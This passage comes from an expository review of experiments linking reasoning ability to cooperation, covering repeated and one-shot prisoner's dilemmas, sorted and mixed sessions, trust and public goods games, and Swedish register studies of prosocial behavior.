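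Players counted as level 1 or 2 only if they chose a strategy that paid well given a particular kind of forecast, so these groups were bound to respond to the payoffs. For the same reason, the players who fit neither level include many who defected when cooperation paid well and cooperated when it didn't. The table is therefore not independent evidence that deep thinkers respond to incentives. A more informative result is that players with higher reasoning scores were more likely to be at level 2.

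Thinking further ahead also does not always produce better forecasts. At a payoff of 32 points, 68 percent of all players chose a strategy that opens with defection. Level-2 players, who think further ahead than level-1 players, had expected 72 percent to do so, while level-1 players had expected only 38 percent. At 48 points, 30 percent chose such a strategy. Level-1 players predicted this exactly, but level-2 players expected 14 percent because they assumed that others would respond sensibly to the higher payoff, and many did not. This mistake did little harm, because cooperation was worthwhile at either rate.

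The same figures help explain why ability was linked to level-2 reasoning but not to cooperation. At 48 points, nearly everyone at either level opened with cooperation, and the players who defected were those who fit neither level. Someone with a higher reasoning score was about 5 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 and 4 percentage points less likely to be at level 1, so she was only about 1 percentage point less likely to fit neither. At 40 points, moving 5 percent of players from level 1 to level 2 would make opening defections only about 1 percentage point more common, which would be very hard to detect.

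### Did removing errors remove the link with cooperation?

If higher scorers cooperate more because they make fewer errors in carrying out their strategies, the link between scores and cooperation should disappear when a computer carries out the strategies instead. Gill and Rosokha point out that their design rules out such errors, and their data show no link. This is important evidence for the error account, but several other differences from the Warwick experiment could have produced the same result.

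The menu and training at Purdue gave every player the strategies. If low scorers at Warwick defected because they hadn't thought of a good conditional strategy or hadn't realized how well it would do, the Purdue design would have helped them with both problems. It also kept players from changing strategies during a supergame. Cooperation at each payoff stayed fairly stable over the 25 supergames at Purdue, whereas at Warwick the difference between the groups emerged as they gained experience.

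The Purdue students also played in mixed sessions rather than sessions sorted by score, and in mixed sessions a person's own score usually has only a weak relationship with her cooperation, even when she makes every move herself. The result is also an average over three payoffs. Good reasoning favors defection at 32 points and cooperation at 48, so the effects of ability at different payoffs could partly cancel out. The 11-item test used at Purdue also measures ability less precisely than the 30 matrices used at Warwick, which makes any relationship harder to find.

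The menu probably did not distort people's choices much. Gill and Rosokha selected most of the ten strategies because they were the most common in earlier experiments, and other researchers have found that people choose a similar mix of strategies whether they pick them in advance or play round by round. But this evidence is about the average player, so it doesn't show that the menu leaves the difference between high and low scorers unchanged.

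A more direct test would give everyone the same menu and training, then have half the players carry out their chosen strategy by hand. If reasoning scores predicted cooperation only in that half, errors in carrying out the strategy would be the likely reason. Another version could have the computer carry out every strategy but ask players to write their own, which would show how much the menu had helped.

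The evidence so far favors the error account, because higher scorers clearly made fewer errors in the Warwick games with a temptation to defect. The evidence that they also choose better strategies comes mainly from the best-reply comparison, where it is hard to separate a player's skill from the effect of the people she played with. The Purdue data also give good evidence that higher scorers think further ahead about other people's strategies, but this did not make them more cooperative overall.

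### Prices at petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, nearby sellers face a similar dilemma when they set prices. Each can win customers today by cutting its price, but if its rivals cut theirs too, they may all earn less. Gill and Rosokha report that Han, Huffman and Liu (2026), in *Minds, Models and Markets*, found that petrol station managers with high cognitive skill set higher prices.

Han and colleagues explain this with a level-k model of repeated pricing. In the model, a level-2 manager expects rivals to respond to a price cut and a level-1 manager does not, so the level-2 manager expects to gain less from cutting. The researchers estimated managers' levels from survey questions about pricing, which carried no reward for good answers, and from a variant of the 11–20 game, played once. In the original game, two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what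 they request. A player who requests exactly one unit less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 units.

The finding fits the idea that ability helps people anticipate how others will react, and it comes from managers making decisions at work rather than students playing for small sums. The explanation is less certain than the finding. Skilled managers might also charge more because they run stations in better locations or offer better service, and a person's level in a one-shot game may not carry over to pricing, where rivals meet every day. If the explanation is right, skill at sustaining cooperation has little to do with kindness in this case, since the sellers benefit from high prices at their customers' expense.

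## What happens when people of different ability play together?

The Warwick comparison between sorted and unsorted groups was less reliable than the rest of that study because the two sets of sessions took place more than two years apart. Proto and colleagues focused on this comparison in their 2022 Heidelberg experiment and also examined how high and low scorers affect each other's play.

### Separate and mixed sessions

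Of the 214 participants, 108 played in sessions separated by score, four for people who had scored above the median and four for the rest. The other 106 played in eight mixed sessions. To make the mixed sessions similar, the researchers ranked people by score and assigned them alternately to different sessions.

The game was the prisoner's dilemma from the main Warwick treatment, with δ = 0.75. All 16 sessions used the same sequence of random numbers, drawn in advance, so differences in the length of supergames can't explain the results. Play stopped after 45 minutes or 42 supergames, whichever came first. The table compares each kind of separate session with the mixed ones, with standard errors in brackets:

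| Difference from mixed sessions | High-score sessions | Low-score sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate, first 20 supergames (percentage points) | +10 (4) | −22 (5) |
| Cooperation rate, later supergames (percentage points) | +7 (5) | −22 (6) |
| Points per round, first 20 supergames | +2.5 (0.9) | −5.6 (1.3) |
| Points per round, later supergames | +1.7 (1.4) | −5.7 (1.6) |

After the first 20 supergames, the high-score sessions were no longer significantly ahead of the mixed ones, but the low-score sessions were as far behind as before. Averaged over the high-score and low-score sessions, sorting lowered cooperation by 6 or 7 percentage points and earnings by 1.5 to 2 points per round. The Warwick estimates were 8 percentage points for cooperation and 2 points per round for earnings. The Heidelberg estimates are more trustworthy because the researchers accounted for people in the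 same session influencing each other, although 16 sessions is still few.

The experiment also replicated the Warwick finding that the groups start out alike and diverge with experience. Reasoning scores did not predict cooperation in the very first round. Over the first 20 supergames, the odds that a player would open by cooperating rose per supergame by about 32 percent in the high-score sessions, 14 percent in the mixed sessions and 6 percent in the low-score sessions.

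Low-score groups did better in Heidelberg than at Warwick, where their cooperation rate stayed at about 40 percent. In Heidelberg it rose over time, and in the second half of the experiment low scorers began to catch up in how often they opened with cooperation. The evidence for this catch-up is limited because the method excludes everyone who made the same opening choice throughout, leaving only 654 choices. Over all rounds, the low-score sessions stayed 22 points behind. Low scorers may have become better at starting cooperation than at sustaining it.

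### Who gains and who loses from mixing?

According to Proto and colleagues, mixing benefits low scorers, harms high scorers and raises average earnings. The benefit is better established than the harm. The table above compares whole sessions, so part of each difference could come from the players' own scores. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the middle third of scorers. Among these players, cooperation was about 30 percentage points lower in low-score sessions than in mixed ones, a larger gap than before. The gap between high-score and mixed sessions seemed to shrink, so an average player gained little from being surrounded by high scorers.

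Low scorers also played differently in the mixed sessions. The strategy Always Defect best described their play in only 13 percent of blocks of supergames, less than half the share in the separate sessions.

Part of the reason may be that they learned faster. The researchers fitted a model in which each player forms an expectation from how earlier partners opened, giving less weight to partners she met longer ago. Higher scorers discounted old experience more heavily (the correlation with IQ was 0.35), so their expectations changed faster. Low scorers changed their expectations faster in mixed sessions than in separate ones, perhaps because partners who play consistently are easier to learn from. Once players had formed an expectation, their scores did not predict how well they responded to it. Quick updating helps when a group's behavior is changing, as it was during the first 20 supergames,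 but it is not always an advantage.

A player's cooperation rate can also change with her partners, even if her strategy stays the same. Suppose she uses Tit-for-Tat in supergames of four rounds. She cooperates in all four rounds if her partner also uses Tit-for-Tat, but only in the first if her partner always defects. If 6 percent of her partners always defect, as the researchers estimated for the high-score sessions, she cooperates about 96 percent of the time. If 29 percent do, as in the low-score sessions, she cooperates about 78 percent of the time. That difference is more than half of the actual gap between the two kinds of session.

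### Did high scorers become harsher?

When high scorers cooperated and their partner defected, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round in mixed sessions than in high-score ones. The effect is moderate. For example, a high scorer who would cooperate 30 percent of the time after such a round in a high-score session would do so about 21 percent of the time in a mixed one. Low scorers responded to such a defection in much the same way whether or not the session was mixed.

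Proto and colleagues also cite their estimates of players' strategies. Always Cooperate fitted 66 percent of high scorers' blocks of play in the high-score sessions and 56 percent in the mixed ones, which suggests that they were more lenient among themselves. This evidence is weaker because Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim all produce the same choices when nobody defects, and the researchers counted a block towards every strategy that fitted it equally well. Always Cooperate will fit more often wherever partners defect less, even if nobody has become more lenient. High scorers' use of the other three strategies did not differ significantly between the two settings.

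### How errors could make harsh strategies spread

The researchers explain the harsher play with an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Before each supergame, every player chooses Always Defect, Grim or Tit-for-Tat. From time to time, some players switch to whichever strategy would earn the most against the current mix. The main results are the same if players instead copy others who have earned more. If players make even occasional errors, the only stable outcomes are those in which everyone uses the same strategy. Which strategy that is depends on the starting mix.

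The simplest version of the model includes only errors in which a player loses track of her place in her strategy. These don't affect Always Defect, which prescribes the same move every time. But they reduce what two conditional cooperators earn together, because one of them starts punishing for no reason and the other responds. They also help a player who always defects, since a partner using Grim will sometimes go back to cooperating by mistake and be exploited again.

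The table applies the model's equations to the Heidelberg game. It shows points per round, except in the last column. Two players who always defect earn 25 points each, whatever the error rate.

| Chance of losing track, per player and round | Grim against Grim | Always Defect against Grim | Grim against Always Defect | Break-even share of Grim players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.8 | 16% |
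| 5% | 43.3 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 25% |
| 10% | 40.6 | 33.1 | 20.8 | 36% |

In a hypothetical group, 30 percent of players start with Grim and the rest always defect. If players lose track 5 percent of the time, Grim earns more, so others switch to it and the group becomes cooperative. If they lose track 10 percent of the time, Always Defect earns more and takes over.

Tit-for-Tat has an advantage over Grim when errors are rare, because after an error, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns cooperating, while two Grim players stop cooperating. At an error rate of 5 percent, a Tit-for-Tat pair earns about 44.3 points per round, compared with 43.3 for a Grim pair. As errors become more frequent, this advantage shrinks, and Grim wins from a larger range of starting mixes of strategies.

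In the low-score sessions, Always Defect accounted for just over 40 percent of play at first and just over 20 percent later. Proto and colleagues suggest that frequent early errors can push a group so far towards defection that it does not fully recover when errors become rarer.

Sessions with more errors also had more use of Always Defect, as the model predicts. But the researchers inferred both from the same choices, and they did not control how many errors people made. Anything else that led low scorers to defect could have produced the same pattern.

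The model also doesn't explain well why high scorers became harsher in mixed sessions, because error rates there were only slightly higher. Players chose the wrong action 3.8 percent of the time in mixed sessions and 2.8 percent in high-score sessions, and they lost track of their strategy 1.8 and 1.5 percent of the time. With both kinds of error included, the break-even share of Grim players rises only from about 22 to 24 percent. The rate of constant defection differed more, at 11 percent of blocks in mixed sessions and 6 percent in high-score sessions. A high scorer whose partner defected in the first round of a mixed session therefore had more reason to expect further defections, which may explain the harsher response better than errors do.

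### When the experimenter adds the errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* describes a 2012 experiment at Harvard by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which errors made players more lenient. A computer sometimes changed a player's move to the opposite one, with a probability that everyone knew. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

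The continuation probability was 7/8, which gives an average of eight rounds. In the three treatments compared below, each player earned 6 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator lost 2. The figures are for the last four supergames:

| | No changed moves | 1 in 16 changed | 1 in 8 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
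| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Used Always Defect (estimate) | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Cooperation rate, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Many players said they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. A common strategy in the treatments with errors was Tit-for-2-Tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

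Players may have responded to errors so differently in the two experiments partly because of where the errors came from. Proto and colleagues point out that punishing a partner can't make a computer more accurate, but it might make a careless person pay more attention. The possible gain from leniency was also larger relative to the loss at Harvard, where cooperating with a defector reduced a player's earnings by 2 points and restoring joint cooperation added 6 points in each later round. In Heidelberg the figures were 13 and 23, and supergames were half as long, so players had less time to recover a loss. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the game the same and vary only whether the errors came from a computer or from the players.

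The findings also conflict less than they appear to. When the computer changed one move in eight, more players always defected, as the evolutionary model would predict, though many others became more lenient. The model could not have predicted the leniency because its three strategies don't include Tit-for-2-Tats or anything similar.

### Telling players each other's scores

Proto and colleagues compare their mixed sessions to Moving to Opportunity, an American program that helped poor families move to better-off neighborhoods. But neighbors, unlike the players in Heidelberg, usually have some idea of each other's ability, which could reduce the benefits of mixing.

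Lambrecht and colleagues tested the effect of such information with 430 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, 100 of whom played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and continuation probability as before. All of them first took the matrix test. In some sessions, the screen then showed each player her own score as a dot on a line from 0 to 36, and her partner's as a short band. The band covered two possible scores so that players could not easily recognize someone they had met before. In the other sessions, this part of the screen was blank.

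Showing the scores made players about 12 percentage points less likely to start a supergame by cooperating. Among players who had scored higher than their partner, the drop was 12.5 points and statistically significant. The evidence for a drop was weaker among those who had scored lower. The drop was larger when the two scores were further apart, even in the first round of the session, when the scores were all that players knew about each other.

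When the screen showed the scores, the lower scorer in each pair earned about 2.3 points less in the opening rounds, while the higher scorer's earnings hardly changed. Higher scorers' caution therefore reduced their partners' earnings without increasing their own.

The researchers conclude that higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less, but they did not ask players what they expected their partners to do. Higher scorers might also have defected because they thought low scorers would keep cooperating and be easy to exploit, or because the display made the game feel like a contest.

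The estimates of players' strategies don't explain the drop of 12.5 points in opening cooperation. Of the four strategies in the analysis, only Always Defect opens with defection, and in the first half of the session the share of higher scorers using it was almost the same with the display (14 percent) as without it (13 percent). Some higher scorers may have defected once to test their partner and then reciprocated. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the experiment had only six prisoner's dilemma sessions and the analysis does not fully account for players in the same session influencing each other.

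### Who gives way?

The other 330 participants played the Battle of the Sexes, where each player prefers a different way of coordinating. The player who accepted her partner's preferred outcome earned 25 points in one version, as at Warwick, and 12 in the other. Her partner earned 48 in both.

| Effect of showing the scores | Giving way pays 25 | Giving way pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scorer insists on her favorite | +6 percentage points | no clear change |
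| Higher scorer gets her favorite | no clear change | no clear change |
| Lower scorer gets her favorite | −6 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| The pair coordinates | −5 percentage points | no clear change |

When giving way earned 25 points, higher scorers insisted on their favorite outcome more often but did not get it more often, because more pairs failed to coordinate. Lower scorers were worse off, as they had been in the prisoner's dilemma.

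When giving way earned only 12 points, lower scorers did better if the screen showed the scores. The researchers suggest that lower scorers were less willing to accept such a small share, and that higher scorers anticipated this and stopped trying to make them give way. The strategy estimates for the first half of the session fit this account. When the scores were shown, the share of lower scorers using strategies that start by insisting rose from 56 to 69 percent in the 12-point version, but fell from 58 to 40 percent in the version where giving way earned 25. These differences had mostly faded by the second half, as players gained experience of how others behaved.

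Many players scored near the middle of their session, so they met both higher-scoring and lower-scoring partners. Lambrecht and colleagues could therefore compare how the same player treated each kind of partner. In the version where giving way earned 25 points, a player insisted on her favorite outcome about 9 percentage points more often when she could see that her partner had scored lower than she had. When players couldn't see the scores, they treated both kinds of partner alike.

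## Do people with higher scores cooperate less when a game is played once?

One-shot games can help separate kindness from skill, because cooperating brings no later reward. Higher scorers should cooperate more than other people if they are kinder, but not if they are only more skilful. Researchers have found both patterns.

### A small experiment in London

*Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) reports on 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, who played a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator nothing. Partners sat alone in separate rooms and never met. Half the players chose in front of a blank screen. The others watched a video of a young man who was playing the same game and occasionally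 looked into the camera. Afterwards, everyone took a 33-item matrix test.

Of the 38 people with scores at or below the median, 53 percent cooperated, compared with 37 percent of the 30 people above it. The difference is not statistically significant, because its standard error in groups this small is about 12 percentage points. The researchers rely instead on an analysis of exact scores that controls for sex and the video. There, people who scored 15 IQ points higher had about half the odds of cooperating (p < 0.05). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 4 percent to a 72 percent reduction in the odds, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

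The link also came entirely from people who scored at or below the median, among whom cooperation fell steeply as scores rose. For people above the median, the estimate was slightly positive but imprecise. This may be because some of the lowest scorers did not understand the payoff table. A player who chooses at random cooperates half the time on average, which is close to the 53 percent cooperation rate in the lower group.

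Kanazawa and Fontaine prefer an evolutionary explanation. They argue that our ancestors almost never dealt with anonymous strangers they were certain not to meet again, so people have trouble fully accepting that they are in such a situation. In their view, general intelligence evolved to handle unfamiliar problems, so more intelligent people should find it easier to grasp that nobody can reward or punish them.

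The defection result fits this theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that higher scorers understand the rules better. The video allowed a more specific test. If less intelligent people respond to a face on a screen as though it could see them, the video should affect them more. The researchers concluded that they had no statistical support for this part of the theory. The video seemed to raise cooperation a great deal among lower scorers and not at all among higher scorers, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

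### The same students in both kinds of game

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues had the same people play one-shot and repeated games, and measured generosity separately from reasoning. They tested students at Universitat Jaume I in Spain in December 2014. In the first session, the students took an abstract reasoning test, earning €0.25 for each right answer, and played a dictator game, in which each decided how much of €10 to give to a stranger who had no say. About 80 percent gave something, and the median gift was €1.40.

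The researchers then split the students at the median on both measures. The following week, 162 of them returned and played only with members of their own group, without knowing the groups existed.

Players first played ten one-shot games against changing partners. Each player earned €20 if both cooperated and €10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned €28 and the cooperator earned nothing. Players then played three repeated games of ten rounds, each game with a new partner, for a tenth of those amounts per round. The researchers paid for only one of the four tasks, drawn at random. If that was the one-shot series, they paid for only one of its games, so that money won in one game would not affect choices in the next. Before every choice, players predicted what their partner would do and what share of players would cooperate.

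The last two columns below convert the study's estimates into odds of cooperating relative to the first group, holding players' expectations about others constant.

| Group | Players | Average gift | Right answers (of 40) | Odds, one-shot games | Odds, first repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less generous, lower reasoning | 42 | €0.45 | 18.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Less generous, higher reasoning | 46 | €0.43 | 29.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
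| More generous, lower reasoning | 42 | €4.15 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| More generous, higher reasoning | 32 | €3.52 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

People with higher reasoning scores cooperated less in the one-shot games. The gap was clearest in the first two games, because cooperation then fell in every group and reached zero in three of the four groups at some point between the fifth and ninth games. In an analysis of exact scores rather than groups, ten more right answers were associated with about 60 percent lower odds of cooperating in the one-shot games and about 80 percent higher odds in the first repeated game. By the third repeated game, reasoning scores made no difference. Players' expectations of their current partner, which depended heavily on how that partner had already behaved, mattered far more.

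Each extra euro a student had given away raised the odds of cooperating in the one-shot games by about 22 percent but had no effect in any of the repeated games.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability counteracts altruism in one-shot games and reinforces it in the first repeated game, but their estimates support only part of this. In the one-shot games, high scorers cooperated less and generous people cooperated more, so generous high scorers cooperated about as often as ungenerous low scorers. But generosity mattered as much for high scorers, whose odds of cooperating rose from 0.2 to 0.8 with generosity, as for low scorers, whose odds rose from 1 to 3.1. In the repeated game, none of the differences between the four groups was statistically significant, so there is little sign that ability and altruism strengthened each other.

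The change in sign for reasoning matters more because it comes from the same people. However, they all played the one-shot games first, so practice could explain part of the change. Each group also had only two sessions, and players in a session influence one another. The first game avoids both problems because nobody had yet seen anyone else's choice, and higher scorers cooperated significantly less in that game too.

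Players rarely cooperated while expecting their partner to defect. Such choices made up 1.5 percent of decisions by the less generous players in the one-shot games and 2.8 percent of those by the more generous players. Even the students who gave €4 to a stranger mostly cooperated when they thought their partner would too.

### When the second player can see what the first one did

The largest experiment suggests the opposite. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) tested about 1,000 trainee truck drivers at a company training school in the United States. Two anonymous players started with $5 each. The first either kept the $5 or sent all of it to the second, who could then send back any whole number of dollars up to $5. The experimenters doubled any money sent. Each player ended up with $10 if both sent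 $5, and with $5 if neither sent anything.

Every trainee made choices for both roles. As second movers, they decided how much to return if the first player sent $5 and how much if she sent nothing.

Trainees with higher scores on a matrix test were more likely to send the $5. The estimated difference between the lowest and the highest scorer was 28 percentage points. It fell to 25 points when the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, and to 21 when they also controlled for how much more each trainee expected to get back after sending. The 21-point estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

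Kanazawa and Fontaine discount this finding because the effect is no longer significant at the 5 percent level after controlling for risk tolerance. But the estimate hardly changed, so risk tolerance explains little of it. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, a review that pools earlier studies, also found a weaker link between ability and risk-taking than some of those studies suggested, and no link for gambles that involve losses.

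First movers could profit from sending money. Second movers who had received the $5 returned $3.73 on average, which became $7.46 after doubling. A selfish first mover who foresaw this might well have sent the $5, depending on how much she expected the second mover to send her if she kept it. First movers' choices therefore don't show whether they were being kind or had correctly predicted a profit.

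The second mover's choice is more informative because she has nothing left to gain. If she cared only about money, she would return nothing, whether or not she had received $5. Higher scorers returned slightly more than others when they had received $5 (a correlation of 0.09) and less when they had received nothing (−0.17). Greater skill at making money cannot explain why they returned more after receiving $5. Higher scorers distinguished more sharply between partners who had cooperated and partners who had not, rather than being more generous to everyone.

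The setting may have encouraged this. The trainees had just joined the same company and took part in groups of 20 to 30 at its school. Although their choices were anonymous, they may have felt more obliged to one another than students who never see their partner.

### Public goods games

In *Smart or Selfish*, Lohse (2014) had 284 students in Heidelberg play one-shot public goods games in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, worth €0.20 each if she kept them. Each token she put into the common pot gave every member, including her, €0.10, so she lost €0.10 and the other three together gained €0.30.

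Lohse measured ability with the three-question cognitive reflection test. In the basic version of the game, students who got every question wrong contributed 44 percent of their tokens, while those who got every question right contributed 73 percent. The correlation between score and contribution was 0.34. Most of the difference came from students who contributed everything. They made up 15 percent of the lowest scorers and 50 percent of the highest. The share who contributed nothing was about the same at every score.

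Some contributions in such games come from people who misread the incentives. To estimate how many, Lohse had another 64 students share the pot with a computer whose contributions he had fixed in advance. A student who put a token into this pot lost money and benefited nobody.

| Reflection score | Contributed with human partners | Contributed with a computer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 44% | 36% | 8 points |
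| 3 of 3 | 73% | 25% | 48 points |

The lowest scorers gave about as much to the computer as to other people, so confusion could account for most of their apparent cooperation. The highest scorers gave far more to people than to the computer. The computer sessions were small, and scores were not significantly related to contributions in them. In the published version, *Smart or selfish* (2016), reflection scores are also only weakly related to understanding the incentives. Still, if confusion affects the comparison, it makes the link between ability and cooperation in this game look weaker than it is.

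An earlier paper by Millet and Dewitte, *Altruistic behavior as a costly signal of general intelligence* (2007), also linked ability with giving. As Kanazawa and Fontaine describe the experiment, four people had to raise a set amount together, and participants first watched the others miss the target twice by a few percent. Those who then paid more than their share scored significantly higher on an intelligence test than those who paid exactly their share or less. But those who paid exactly their share scored no higher than those who paid less.

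Millet and Dewitte explain the result with costly signaling theory. Intelligent people sacrifice less when they give things away, because they can expect to earn the resources back, so giving can be reliable evidence of intelligence. But the theory is hard to apply to anonymous gifts, because no one knows who gave them. The near misses suggest a simpler explanation. After seeing a group fall 2 percent short, a player could reasonably think that giving a little extra would secure the benefit for everyone, herself included.

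Other public goods results go in the opposite direction. Lohse cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2014) in which strict free-riders had higher reflection scores than both conditional and unconditional cooperators.

### Giving when there is nothing to gain

Dictator games involve no strategy because the recipient cannot respond. In the Spanish experiment, students with higher reasoning scores gave slightly less (a correlation of −0.17), but Chen and colleagues (2013) found that people with higher SAT scores gave more.

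In a 2023 working paper, Elinder and Erixson review nine earlier laboratory studies of ability and giving, including Kanazawa and Fontaine's. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no relationship. This tally doesn't account for the size or quality of each study, but it gives no reason to expect a strong effect in either direction.

For children, the answer may depend on the game. Han, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior*, found that more intelligent children behaved more prosocially than their classmates in complicated games but not in simple ones. In one of the complicated games, children proposed how to divide something and then swapped roles with the recipient, so a child who thought ahead had a selfish reason to be fair.

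People with higher scores don't consistently accept any offer in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. The responder earns the most by accepting any positive offer. In *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, people who did better on five math questions demanded higher minimum offers and were no more likely than others to propose an even split. However, *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of many such experiments, reports that other researchers have found that people with higher ability accept lower offers.

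Evidence from outside the laboratory is much more uniform. Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, linked the military test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men, to official records from later in life. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 percent more likely to donate to charity, 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. Turnout in the election studied, for the European Parliament, was 45.5 percent, so the difference in voting is roughly 14 percentage points.

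Intelligent people may come from families that encourage prosocial behavior. To account for this, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that about half of the original association disappeared among 5,786 pairs. The higher-scoring twin was still more likely to donate and vote, but the difference in car ownership was no longer significant. In the working paper, which used nearly the same twins, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 26 percent higher chance of donating and an 11 percent higher chance of voting. Income explained almost none of the association, and education explained only part of it.

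The twin comparison does not remove every inherited difference, since the researchers did not separate identical from fraternal pairs. The tax register also misses small and anonymous gifts. Giving and voting differ from one-shot games too, because a donor or voter may act from habit or for the approval of friends and relatives. In a smaller group of about 600 Swedes who answered a survey, higher scorers also described themselves as more altruistic. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes another survey, in which more intelligent people reported more empathy and a stronger moral identity. People can flatter themselves in surveys, but there is no obvious reason why intelligent people would do so more.

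### Why might the results differ?

Whether players move together or in turn could matter a great deal. Take a player in the Spanish experiment who dislikes exploiting a cooperator so much that she would pay €12 to avoid it, but who doesn't mind defecting on a defector. If she knows that her partner has cooperated, she cooperates too, because it costs her only €8. When they choose at the same time, she has to weigh that net benefit of €4 against a loss of €10 if her partner defects. With *q* as the chance that the partner cooperates, she should cooperate if

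4*q* > 10(1−*q*),

which means *q* > 10/14, or about 71 percent. The same person would therefore return a favor as a second mover and defect in a simultaneous game where she expected little cooperation.

Higher scorers also predicted others' choices more accurately in both experiments. On average, the truck drivers thought that 50 percent of first movers would send the $5, but 67 percent did. Higher scorers guessed closer to the actual rate, so they expected more cooperation than lower scorers did. In Spain there was little cooperation, and higher scorers expected less of it than lower scorers did. They may have been more accurate in Spain partly because of the design, which paired them with other high scorers, who defected more.

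Expectations are not the whole explanation. The Spanish result held when the researchers controlled for them, and the result for first movers among the truck drivers also held, but more weakly.

Misunderstanding the game is probably part of why higher scorers defect more in some experiments. In a one-shot dilemma, a confused player sometimes cooperates, while a selfish player who understands the game never does. If low scorers are confused more often, they will look kinder than they are. This could plausibly explain the London result, since players there had only written instructions. It explains the Spanish result less well, because those students first answered training questions about the game.

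The cost of cooperating does not explain the difference between the truck drivers and the students. A driver who sent $5 gave her partner $10. In Spain, cooperating cost €8 or €10 and gave the partner €20 or €18, which is a similar rate. All of these experiments used small stakes, and none varied them. The rate may matter more in dictator games, where giving usually just moves money from one person to another. *Angels and Demons*, an experiment on moral dilemmas, reports that Corgnet and colleagues found more reflective students at Chapman University less likely to insist on equality and also less spiteful. People like that might keep their €10 in a dictator game and still pay into a pot that doubles the money.

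Another possibility is that people cooperate out of habits formed in everyday life, where they usually meet again. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), which pools 67 experiments, calls this the social heuristics hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people intuitively do what usually benefits them and adjust to the situation when they deliberate, so those who think more carefully should cooperate less in a one-shot game. The prediction is much the same as that of Kanazawa and Fontaine's theory, but the hypothesis attributes the mistake to experience instead of evolution.

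The hypothesis fits the Spanish students well, but not Lohse's students. In the Spanish study, all the groups cooperated more at the start of the repeated games than in the one-shot games, except the generous low scorers, whose behavior did not change significantly. In Lohse's study, the most reflective students gave the most when they had time to think, the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought made people selfish. When students had to decide within seven seconds, they contributed slightly less, and their contributions were no longer linked to their reflection scores. Goeschl and Lohse (2018) returned to the question in *Cooperation in Public Good Games* because findings on intuition and cooperation conflicted, and they stress that confusion about the rules can distort these findings.

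### How firm is the link with selfish play?

The table shows some of the results on a common scale. The London figure is calculated from the average scores of cooperators and defectors, and the ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Study | Choice | People | Correlation with score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanazawa and Fontaine | Cooperate, simultaneous game | 68 | −0.23 | −0.44 to 0.01 |
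| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Gift in a dictator game | 162 | −0.17 | −0.32 to −0.02 |
| Burks and colleagues | Send $5 first | about 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Burks and colleagues | Return money after receiving $5 | about 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Burks and colleagues | Return money after receiving nothing | about 1,000 | −0.17 | −0.23 to −0.11 |
| Lohse | Contribute to a public good | 108 | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.50 |

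The largest correlations come from the smallest samples, where chance can most easily exaggerate an effect. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and prosocial behavior in economic games and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.26 for individual traits, so a true correlation of 0.3 for a three-question test would be surprising.

The case that higher scorers defect more is reasonable for one kind of game, the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. It rests mainly on two experiments with 230 students in total. Higher scorers defected more in both, and in the better experiment this pattern reversed when the same people played a repeated game. Even in that experiment, the difference between high and low scorers was clearest in the first two encounters.

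There is no good evidence that people with higher ability are generally more selfish in one-shot situations. The Heidelberg students with the highest reflection scores gave the most when other people would benefit, and higher-scoring truck drivers returned more to partners who had trusted them, although they had nothing to gain from it. The Swedish records are further evidence against the idea that intelligent people care less about others, but they provide little information about how people treat an anonymous stranger.

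These results also suggest that higher scorers differ from other people in more than skill. A purely selfish player, however skilled, would never return money as a second mover in a game played once, so some higher scorers apparently care about repaying cooperation. They are also quicker to withhold cooperation from a partner who has given them nothing. In repeated games, however, skill seems to account for much of higher scorers' extra cooperation, and the Warwick players' stated motives did not vary with their scores.

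## What happens when everyone knows which round is the last?

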